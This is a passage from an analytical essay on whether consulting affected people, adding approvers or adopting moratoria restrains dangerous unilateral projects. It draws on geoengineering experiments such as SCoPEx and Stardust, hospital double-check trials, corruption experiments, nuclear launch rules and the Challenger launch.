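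| Did it ask the people who bear the effects? | The list of those invited, compared with an independent account of where the effects fall |
| Could they judge what was proposed? | Published materials, methods, risk assessments and rejected alternatives |
| Did they have enough time? | The dates of the first notice, the deadline for replies and the decision |
| Did the actor consider the replies? | Its published reasons, and versions of the plan from before and after |
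| Did anyone entitled to refuse get the chance? | The law or agreement that creates the right, and a recorded answer |

The first check matters most because answers that can't change the plan have no value as information, however many people give them. An actor who can't name any reply that would change the plan is only notifying people. Openness to change is also hard to verify, since nearly every actor claims to have an open mind. The best evidence is a commitment made in advance, such as a promise to cancel a release if the local council votes against it.

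A plan can stay unchanged even when the consultation was in good faith, because the replies may have been favourable or wrong. The published reasons should then explain why the replies made no difference. The checks should also be proportionate. A balloon carrying instruments doesn't need the years of discussion that a gene drive does.

### A balloon in Sweden and a sprayer in Alameda

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was a project by Harvard's Keutsch Group to study what reflective particles do in the stratosphere. The group planned to use a balloon with propellers to create a small volume of altered air, which it hoped to observe for more than 24 hours. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any particles.

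The Saami, an Indigenous people whose homeland includes Kiruna, were among those who objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that they argued spraying calcium carbonate dust would violate their philosophy towards the Earth and would not address the root causes of climate change. They therefore objected more to the later experiment and the whole technology than to the balloon.

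SCoPEx does well on the first check. Harvard had set up an advisory committee, and the researchers were waiting for its advice before flying. In March 2021 the committee recommended that they suspend the flight until they had engaged with people in Sweden, and they suspended it. They had also published a good deal about their plans. But they had chosen the site and the month before approaching the Saami Council, and the committee meant to represent outside opinion had no Swedish member. It is less clear whether the Saami had a right to refuse, because a flight that released nothing would have had little effect on their land. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the experiment.

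The experiment in Alameda, California, fails the first check. In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to study a way to brighten clouds. The mayor said the city had learned of it from the press. City officials halted the work in May, and in June the council voted unanimously against letting it resume, although the city's consultants had found no measurable health risk to people nearby. Marcus describes residents as outraged that nobody had consulted them.

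The sprayer was already running by the time anyone in Alameda could object. The researchers had not offered the city council a say, but the council was able to stop the sprayer because the city owned the pier where the ship was moored.

In *Reading the Signals*, Thompson (2026) argues that both projects stopped because of consent and process rather than science. He is managing director of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a nonprofit that wants more people involved in these decisions. His description fits Alameda but only partly fits SCoPEx. People who reject the technology itself would probably still have objected if the researchers had consulted them a year earlier. Earlier consultation might have saved Harvard some time and embarrassment, but there is no reason to assume that the flight would have gone ahead.

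### Stardust's principles and its secret particle

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company with $75 million from investors, wants to sell governments a complete system for cooling the planet with engineered particles. In early April 2026 it published four pages of guiding principles and a 14-page paper on safety. Clubic, a French technology site, pointed out that the company did not say in either document what the particle was made of.

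In the safety paper, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) argue that laboratory work and small field experiments can largely settle whether particles would harm people or damage the ozone layer, but that no small experiment can show what a global programme would do to the climate. They therefore propose that operators be able to adjust any system within about a month, over regions about 1,000 kilometres across, in response to what they observe. They leave regulation to governments and say that deciding which climate harms to minimise would take a wide community effort.

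In an email announcing the documents, Stardust (2026) invited scientists to comment on each requirement, and at least one expert responded publicly. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Marianna Linz, a stratospheric physicist at the research nonprofit Reflective, called some of the thresholds arbitrary and said the company had misunderstood which part of the tropical atmosphere controls water vapour in the stratosphere. Outsiders can check the next version of the paper to see whether the company considered her reply.

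But only a small circle of people could compare the particle with the requirements. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study the technology. Stardust disclosed the particle on 14 May, about six weeks after the principles. It is a sphere of amorphous silica half a micron wide, and a second version has a core of calcium carbonate. Because Stardust knew the product when it wrote the safety standard, it could have tailored the standard to fit, and readers who didn't know the product couldn't check. A regulator could avoid this risk by publishing a standard before seeing any product.

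DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* criticizes Stardust for issuing its principles without public comment or community engagement, and only after it had begun developing and testing its technology. (SRM is solar radiation modification, or solar geoengineering.) The complaint about timing is slightly overstated, because Stardust described the principles as an update, so there was an earlier version. The complaint about consultation seems right. Stardust says it worked with experts in governance, law and ethics, but it doesn't mention asking anyone who would live under the particles. Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, had advised the company in a 2024 report to appoint an advisory group that included civil society and to consult experts on a draft code of conduct, according to SRM360's *Governance recommendations for Stardust*. When the new principles appeared,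 he called them welcome but insufficient, because they did not explain how the company was putting them into practice.

The principles are also voluntary. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company's leaders say they would allow the technology's use only if a national government decided it was safe and necessary. That condition rules out use by a rogue company or a billionaire, but not by a free driver, since one government's approval would be enough and the policy gives other governments no right to object. Yanai Yedvab, the chief executive, hopes that governments will eventually decide together, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, but the company's condition doesn't require this.

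Reports conflict on whether Stardust was about to start testing outdoors. In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that Stardust had raised money to test its technology in the field, and in April Linz referred to contained outdoor experiments "supposedly beginning this month". But the news site Infobae, summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that Yedvab said the company would do no field tests until there were specific regulations.

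The reported plan was for a sealed test in which a modified jet flying at 18 kilometres would draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it inside the aircraft, without releasing any. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in its tracker of outdoor experiments, describes this plan but adds that, according to later reporting, the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. The company's safety paper is more permissive than Yedvab's answer. It relies on "small-scale field experiments" for much of the safety case, and the passage gives no date for them and doesn't require them to wait for new rules. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), a later article by Stardust staff and a co-author, argues that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would need, which suggests that the company still expects to release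 some before governments decide.

Most likely, Stardust considered sealed tests for around April 2026, has since dropped or postponed them, and expects to do field experiments eventually. Yedvab said in an interview that regulation must come first, but nothing seems to hold the company to that promise.

There is a similar dispute about Stardust's past experiments. The public first heard of them from a leaked 2023 presentation to investors, which mentioned outdoor experiments with "test particles" at low altitude. Stardust told SRM360 that it was checking measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. If so, the experiments were harmless and hardly anyone would have expected a consultation about them, but the public had only the company's account of what they were.

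### Consulting about dangerous information

The most serious objection to consultation is that advisers can leak a dangerous secret, as with the airborne virus. The model from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a scientist has discovered a method whose publication would be worth −1. She can show it to advisers whose errors are independent of hers and publish only if the average of everyone's estimates is positive. Suppose also that each adviser has a 2 percent chance of leaking the method, which would do as much harm as publishing it.

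If she asks nobody, she publishes 15.9 percent of the time. With two or three advisers, the method gets out only about 8 percent of the time, whether through a leak or a mistaken decision to publish. With nine advisers, that rises to about 17 percent, so asking nobody would have been slightly safer. The 2 percent leak risk per adviser is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The first few opinions provide most of the benefit, while each extra adviser adds nearly the same risk of a leak.

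By custom, a computer security researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has repaired it. This consultation gives the manufacturer time to reduce the harm, and the deadline prevents it from blocking publication.

In June 2017, researchers at Google told Intel and other chip makers about flaws in their processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's private data. The companies worked on repairs for about seven months and planned a public announcement for 9 January 2018. Outsiders guessed what was happening from changes to the Linux operating system, and the news came out six days early, but by then many of the repairs were ready. The group that knew about the flaws was small enough to keep them secret for most of the planned period. It was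 also a commercial group, and Intel had told some of its large customers but not the American government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when the public did.

A custom like this works only if somebody can fix the problem, and there may be nobody who can do that for an engineered virus. The scientist can still ask people about the kind of discovery she has made without revealing the details, for example whether they would want anyone to publish a way of making a known virus airborne. She would learn what risks they would accept, but not whether she has misjudged the biology. To check the biology, she needs two or three specialists who don't share her assumptions or her interest in publishing.

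None of this excuses secrecy about the Stardust particle. Amorphous silica isn't dangerous to know about, and the company was seeking patents on it. Companies have a reason to describe commercial secrets as dangerous, so the specialists who see the full details should also judge whether the secrecy is necessary.

### Consultation after the decision

Consultation can also make a finished decision look like a shared one. DSG makes this objection about Stardust, warning that setting out principles without verification, without involving affected communities or without full disclosure creates a "legitimacy mirage". People then ask whether the company is following its own rules instead of who should write them. Thompson adds that Stardust released its research as a finished system, like a product launch, which encourages people to argue about whether to deploy it before anyone has settled how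 research should proceed.

Some evidence suggests that Stardust saw the commercial value of public approval. Politico's *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* reports that when Yedvab first approached Pasztor, he wanted advice on building the public credibility the company would need to win government contracts. But a company can want credibility for selfish reasons and still earn it. Yedvab himself says that nobody should take a drug company's word that its cure is safe, which is why regulators exist. Shuchi Talati, who founded DSG, likewise says Stardust can't "self-certify". She and Yedvab disagree mainly about what a company should do while there is no regulator.

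The objection is a good reason to distrust the word "consultation", but not to stop asking people. If an actor has already decided, it should say so and call the process notification, which misleads nobody. If it hasn't, it should state in advance what is still open, let participants publish their own account of the process, and not count their attendance as support.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, comes closer to this in a project on possible stratospheric materials. ARIA's *SAIM outline engagement plan* describes testing the materials in a specialised container without releasing them. The researchers would engage with local people first, while approval could still be refused, and would publish their risk assessments before any outdoor activity. As written, the plan passes the first check. A skeptic could still object that the Centre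 for Climate Repair at Cambridge, which is leading the engagement, is hardly neutral about whether such research should happen.

### Whether consultation makes a project safer

Much of the case for consultation in geoengineering is about trust. *American Geophysical Union Proposes Ethics for Geoengineering* (Zhang, 2024) reports that the union proposed its ethical principles to build public trust after local opposition had blocked several experiments. But people's trust in a project may not match its actual risk. SCoPEx and Alameda are poor evidence that objections reduce risk, because the Swedish flight would have released nothing and the city's consultants found no measurable danger in the salt spray. If those cancellations prevented any harm, it was harm that later, larger projects might have done.

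Better evidence comes from Cairns, Australia, where researchers consulted residents at length before releasing mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders the spread of dengue. The residents' most common concern was safety. *Assessing key safety concerns of a Wolbachia-based strategy* (Popovici et al., 2010) describes the experiments that the team then ran to address those concerns. The team found no sign that the bacterium passed to people through bites or to spiders that ate the mosquitoes. The consultation gave everyone a better estimate of the risk while a bad result could still have stopped the release, although it did not make the mosquitoes any safer.

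In the Lake Lanoux dispute, France at first planned to return only as much water as Spanish farmers were using. During the negotiations it agreed to return the full amount, even though Spain had no veto. But the dispute was about who would bear a known loss, and Spain knew exactly what to ask for, while people whom an unfamiliar technology might harm often don't.

Affected people can also know things that experts have missed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. The government restricted sheep sales, expecting the restrictions to last three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes how the scientists had relied on the way caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas in the acid peat of the hills it stayed available to plants. The farmers knew little about caesium, but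 they knew the land and how sheep grazed it, and they noticed practical flaws in the experiments that the scientists had missed. It is not known whether asking them earlier would have corrected the forecast.

In the broadest survey, *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, Beierle (2002) examined 239 published cases of public involvement in environmental decisions. In most, he found evidence that participants had improved the decision or contributed new information or ideas, and the more intensive processes tended to do better. But he rated the decisions from written case studies and did not measure how much pollution or illness followed. People may also be more likely to write up consultations that went well.

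In geoengineering, consultation and disclosure have so far most clearly affected procedure and what outsiders can check. ARIA (2024) revised its plans for a climate research programme after feedback, adding more detail on how it would govern outdoor experiments and a decision tree for approving them. Independent scientists found possible problems with Stardust's particle within days of the company disclosing it. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, Ali Akherati of Reflective notes that the company measured the particle's chemistry at room temperature, far from stratospheric conditions. He also expects sulphuric acid to condense on the particles, which would make their surface much like that of the sulphate aerosols they are supposed to improve on. David Keith, a physicist at the University of Chicago who supports geoengineering research, praises some of the work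 but thinks the particles' unknown risks are larger than those of sulphate.

These objections may be wrong, and Stardust may have good answers. But they concern the particle's safety, and scientists who hadn't signed a nondisclosure agreement couldn't have raised them in April. So far they have improved what outsiders know about the risk without necessarily changing it. Changing the risk would require Stardust to run the missing tests, and to alter or abandon the particle if the results are bad.

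## Whether additional approvers catch dangerous mistakes

A regulator with the power to refuse could make Stardust run the missing tests, but only if its staff noticed that they were missing. In the committee models, a second approver judges as well as the first and makes separate mistakes, so requiring both to approve stops many more bad initiatives. Some of the best evidence on whether real people behave like this comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it.

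### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals relied on double-checking medications for decades without knowing whether it worked. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, ten of them observational. Only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. Two checkers therefore had 29 percent fewer errors, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medications, and the researchers questioned whether it mattered clinically.

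*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a better test, a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses gave sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. The nurses used a single check for some sets. For others they used an *independent double-check*, where each nurse separately confirms details such as the patient, drug and dose. Double-checks caught 77.7 percent of the errors, compared with 66.3 percent for single checks.

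If the two nurses' mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 11 percent of errors (0.337 squared), and together they would have caught 89 percent. The second check achieved about half of the improvement expected from independent checks. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because some errors are hard for anybody to spot. But the researchers also found *social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard when somebody else shares the task. Nurses with less than five years' experience performed 26 percent better when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

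Experienced nurses caught 63.2 percent of errors with a single check and 82.5 percent with a double check. Less experienced nurses caught 73 percent with a single check and 67 percent with a double check, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The second check therefore showed no clear benefit for the less experienced nurses, whose mistakes hospitals presumably hope it will catch. Double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines, and the researchers suggest that improving nurses' ability to check alone might be a better general policy.

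Nurses on a real ward rarely check as independently as the trial required. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the hospital required an independent double-check. The nurses double-checked more than nine times in ten, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In nearly all the rest, one nurse told the other something about what to expect. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. When double-checking was optional, nurses who did it made somewhat fewer errors, perhaps because they had a particular doubt in mind.

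*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double-checks and how hospitals have tried to prevent this. The main reasons are practical, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse nearby. The review also cites evidence that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, problems that two signatures in the hospital's records would not reveal.

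ECRI's *Independent double checks* argues that double-checks work when people do them properly, and lists detection rates as different as 15 and 95 percent. In one simulation it cites, second nurses caught only 15 percent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist, but 80 percent when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. Second checkers seem to need a specific thing to look for much more than a general duty to approve. In Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, a third of the double-checking pairs identified the planted errors, compared with 9 percent of the others, though two thirds of the pairs still missed something.

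### Two officials and one bribe

Unlike a nurse, who gains nothing from a wrong dose, an approver may profit from an initiative that harms other people. Anti-corruption organisations often recommend the *four-eyes principle*, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich.

In his game, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which tripled on the way. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and deliver a favour. The favour cost the official 4 and gave the briber 16, but it cost the public 24, which the experimenter took from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Everyone played ten rounds with the same partners. In half the treatments, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice,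 they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the deal failed, so either official could veto a favour.

Officials who decided alone completed 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals. If two such officials had decided independently, and either could veto a deal, they should have completed about 6 percent. Instead, pairs completed 47 percent of deals when each official received the full bribe and 42 percent when they had to share it.

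The officials who decided alone weren't necessarily more honest, since an official who keeps the bribe and delivers nothing also prevents the favour. Schikora's explanation is that two people were better at seeing that a briber who gets results will keep paying. The second official improved the decision from the officials' point of view but made the outcome worse for the public.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied dishonesty in a die-rolling game. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number, then a partner who had seen the report did the same. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Honest pairs would match in 16.7 percent of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent. People who played both parts alone reported matches in 55 percent. When the second player received one euro whatever the result,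 pairs reported matches in about 42 percent of rounds, which was about half the original rate but still well above the honest one. The first player's dishonesty also seemed to influence the second. In all five pairs whose first player claimed a six every time, the second player claimed a match every time.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in China and Germany. The published data set covers 504 of their student participants (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015). In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the briber instead of the official. It made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

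All of these people were playing for small sums, with no auditors and no careers at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a real ministry would behave. But a veto probably offers no protection there either if both of the people who hold it want the deal, so two investors in the same dangerous project are a poor check on each other, even if both are honest about everything else.

### What discussion does to risk-taking

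Approvers usually talk before they decide. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave people invented dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail, and asked what odds of success they would want before recommending the risk. After discussing the dilemmas and reaching agreement, groups generally accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand. Psychologists named this the *risky shift*.

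Discussion makes some groups more cautious, because it tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect known as *group polarisation*. Isenberg (1986) reviewed 21 articles on its causes and concluded that members shift partly because they want to compare well with one another, but more because they hear new arguments for the side they already favour. A board meeting will therefore probably strengthen whatever enthusiasm or worry its members already share. Shupp and Williams (2008) found that, with real money at stake, groups of three were more cautious than individuals about the riskiest lotteries, though not about safer ones.

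Groups often fail to bring up facts that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided that candidate's good points among the members, only about 18 percent did. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this type and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the decisive facts were scattered. Members spent most of their time on what they all already knew. A board that wants to use its members' separate knowledge should probably have them write down their judgments and reasons before they meet.

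### Two keys and one president

Governments take extra approvers most seriously when dealing with nuclear weapons. The American *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. In an underground control centre for land-based missiles, two officers check that a launch order is authentic, then turn their keys almost simultaneously in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same before the missiles will launch.

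These officers check that a launch order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The rule protects well against a rogue officer, but it gives nobody a say over a terrible order from the president.

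The US president is the only approver at the top of the nuclear chain of command. He may consult advisers but needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and the secretary of defence has no veto. The president proves his identity with a code from a card he carries, and the Pentagon's command centre passes the order to the crews. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but nobody seems sure how that would work. When senators asked Robert Kehler, a former commander of America's nuclear forces, what would happen if he told the president he wasn't ready to proceed, he said he didn't know exactly.

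This arrangement is meant to allow a fast response. A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. If a president had to find and persuade a second official, the country might lose its chance to retaliate, and an enemy who knew that might be more willing to attack.

That argument applies only when an attack is under way. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that an order to use nuclear weapons first should require the secretary of defence to certify that it is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. An order to retaliate against an incoming nuclear attack would not need these certifications. Neither official would have to decide whether the strike was a good idea, which makes the proposal easier to reconcile with the president's powers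 as commander in chief than a rule requiring the officials' consent.

It would also give the certifiers a specific thing to check, as the better hospital checklists do. But the president appoints them both and can dismiss them, which weakens their incentive to refuse. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy refused and lost his job, but the third official in line complied the same evening. A determined president could probably find someone to certify a first strike too. That would take longer and alarm more people, which could matter a good deal if he was drunk, enraged or misinformed, but much less if he had a settled plan.

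### Submarine B-59

Many people credit Vasili Arkhipov, the most famous additional approver in nuclear history, with preventing a nuclear war, but what happened is less certain than the popular story suggests.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyer crews were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They had orders to use practice depth charges, which only make a loud bang. According to an account in the files of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the crew of the destroyer Beale resented this and also dropped hand grenades, packed in toilet roll tubes so they would explode deeper.

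Much of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, whose recollections were printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, flew into a rage, ordered his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans and die doing it. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

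Popular versions of the story say that two officers voted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Orlov's printed account describes no vote. It says that Savitsky was furious, talked to two colleagues and calmed down. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the order to assemble the torpedo controversial. The account that mentions the grenades says that two other officers would have had to confirm any order from Savitsky to fire. But surviving captains from the four submarines later remembered their instructions differently, including whether they could ever have used the torpedo without an order from Moscow.

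Arkhipov gave his own account in a talk in Moscow in October 1997, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with blinding lights and fired nearby. The captain, Savitsky, could have taken this for an attack, dived and fired back. The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night, but the talk is weaker evidence that Arkhipov personally stopped him.

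The documents support the claim that there was a close call and a consultation, but they don't show how near Savitsky came to firing or whether he needed anyone's agreement. If Arkhipov did restrain him, his advantage was probably his position as chief of staff of the submarine brigade. He held the same rank as Savitsky, so he could disagree without defying a superior. He knew no more than Savitsky did, since both men were in the same hot submarine hearing the same explosions. He was there partly by luck, because the chief of staff had to sail on one of the submarines and happened to be on this one.

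### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger had far more approvers than B-59. NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, from the contractors up to headquarters. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, told NASA by teleconference that the shuttle should not fly the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and they wanted to wait until the rings would be at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous flight.

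NASA managers sharply challenged the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private. During that discussion, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so another manager signed it in Utah and faxed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

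The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's initial recommendation not to launch or its engineers' continuing opposition. They relied on people at lower levels to have resolved any problems, so another approver at the top would have been just as uninformed. McDonald had the right information and refused to sign, but this did not stop the launch because someone else could sign in his place.

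The joint failed in a similar way. It had two O-rings so that the second could seal the gap if the first did not. Thiokol's final recommendation cited the second ring as a reason for confidence, but the same cold affected both rings.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that the managers were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after flights that landed safely, and each time they had agreed to accept a little more damage. If she is right, the problem was more that the approvers had all learned to interpret the evidence in the same way than that they ignored a clear warning. Reviewers at a fifth level, drawn from the same organisation, would probably have learned to interpret it that way too.

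### When another approver helps

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asks whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer, and gives three reasons why they might not. A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once. People may shirk if they expect others to do the work. And people who feel better protected may take greater risks, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Sagan does not claim that redundancy always backfires.

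An incident in August 2007 fits the second reason well. A bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Airmen at several stages should have checked the missiles and didn't, and nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

Sagan's example of adding guards applies less well to approvers. Each extra guard is another insider who might help a thief, and if one guard in a thousand is corrupt, a force of a hundred has almost a 10 percent chance of including at least one who could open a gate alone. When all the approvers must agree, a single corrupt one can't push an initiative through. The danger is that the same person or interest will influence all of them.

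A short calculation combines these effects. Suppose one approver already reviews dangerous initiatives and an organisation adds a second. Let *c* be the chance that she notices a danger that the first has missed, and *r* the chance that her objection stops the initiative. A fraction 1 − *cr* of the missed dangers then still gets through. Let *s* be the factor by which the first approver's misses grow because he relies on her, and *t* the factor by which people propose more dangerous things because they trust the review. The second approver reduces the number of disasters only if

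*s* × *t* × (1 − *cr*) < 1.

If a second approver notices half of the dangerous mistakes the first one misses, and her objections succeed 80 percent of the time, she prevents 40 percent of disasters. If the first approver becomes careless and misses a quarter more, the reduction is only 25 percent. If people also bring forward 40 percent more dangerous proposals, there are 5 percent more disasters than with one approver. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

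Separate information makes *c* larger. An approver who reads only the applicant's summary can find contradictions in it, but not what the applicant left out. For example, Boeing and the American aviation regulator were both responsible for the safety of the 737 MAX, but the regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and depended on Boeing for most of what it knew about a new flight-control system. The regulator's staff did not fully understand the system, which later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

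Separate incentives affect both *c* and *r*, because an approver who will share the profit has little reason to look for a danger and even less to insist on it. Deference has much the same effect, even when no money changes hands. A junior nurse who won't question a senior colleague, or an official whose next job may be at the company she regulates, may sign without providing much of a check. An organisation could deliberately create something like Arkhipov's equal rank by choosing approvers whose pay and promotion don't depend on the applicant.

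An approver's power to refuse is easy to overestimate, because the applicant may be able to overrule her, replace her, or take the form to somebody else. If he can, *r* is much smaller than the written rule implies, though not necessarily zero, since a refusal may create a delay or a record that others notice.

To keep *s* close to 1, an organisation has to stop the approvers from relying on each other. Each can record a conclusion before seeing the other's, and take responsibility for a named part of the review as well as for the whole. The organisation can also plant mistakes and count how many each approver finds, as in the nurses' trial and at airports, which project images of weapons into luggage scans. Planting mistakes is probably the only way to learn, before a real danger arrives, whether a second approver helps.

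The last term, *t*, is the hardest to control, because people who propose risky initiatives may not realise that a review has made them bolder. The evidence for it is also the weakest. It probably varies with how much proposers know about the review, since someone who has seen how little an approver reads has less reason to feel protected by her.

### From wrong doses to catastrophes

*Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) studied emergency departments at six French hospitals, where doctors described their cases to a colleague three times a day and heard the colleague's comments. Among the 840 patients treated with cross-checking, 6.4 percent had an adverse event or near miss, compared with 10.7 percent of the 840 who received standard care. The colleague had no veto, so most of the benefit presumably came from a second person thinking about the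 case.

But most of the improvement was in near misses. Preventable serious events fell by 29 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 57 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether cross-checking prevents serious harm. Serious events were too rare for a trial of 1,680 patients to show this, and catastrophes are much rarer than those events.

Checkers can also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for particular objects, much as airport screeners do. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The nurses in the 2026 trial had more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses. An approver who sees one dangerous proposal in a career will find it much harder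 to stay alert, although a proposal to release a new virus would look more alarming than a routine injection.

A nurse can also usually look up the correct dose. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous method or release an AI model has no correct answer to check against, and may never learn whether a refusal prevented a disaster or wasted an opportunity. Practice improves judgment much less under those conditions.

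A clean record is weak evidence as well. If an approval system has gone 60 years without a catastrophe, the risk could still be nearly 5 percent a year, because a risk that high would produce such a record about one time in twenty. The same record would be unsurprising if the risk were a thousand times smaller. It also can't show whether the second key, the first officer's good sense or luck prevented a catastrophe.

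The sizes of these effects therefore shouldn't be carried over to catastrophic decisions. Double-checking helped nurses catch 11 more errors out of every hundred, but that gives a planner no basis for assuming that a second approver would stop 11 more dangerous initiatives out of every hundred. The ways in which approvers fail are a safer guide, because nurses who loafed, officials who colluded and managers who trusted the level below them failed in similar ways in very different settings. Higher stakes may make people more careful, and they certainly attract more attention. But on the night before Challenger flew, seven lives were at stake and the approvers still relied on one another.

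## Whether moratoria and agreements restrain those who disagree

An approval rule lowers risk only if it binds the people most inclined to go ahead. NASA's approvers failed to stop the Challenger launch, but nobody could launch a shuttle without asking them. A farmer with a smuggled virus or a company with a balloon can act without asking anyone, so it hardly matters how carefully approvers would have judged the request.

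*Coverage* is the share of capable actors that a rule binds in practice. A government that signs an agreement but does nothing to restrain the laboratories on its territory adds little coverage. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of several news organisations that learn something that could harm a person, such as the name of a suspect the police haven't yet charged. A single editor who disagrees can release the name, even if all the others withhold it.

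### One actor outside the rule

When five capable actors with the same errors as before decide by majority vote on an initiative worth −1, the chance that it goes ahead is 3.1 percent. If one of them ignores the vote, like the nation that would cool the planet whatever the other four decided, the chance rises to 17.1 percent. That actor carries out the initiative 15.9 percent of the time. In the other 84.1 percent of cases, there is a 1.4 percent chance that at least three of the remaining four approve, so the total is 0.159 + 0.841 × 0.014, or 17.1 percent.

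That is more than five times the risk under full coverage, but much lower than the 57.8 percent without any rule. Binding four of the five actors achieves about three quarters of the reduction that binding all five would. The risk rises to 29.5 percent with two actors outside the rule and to 40.5 percent with three outside.

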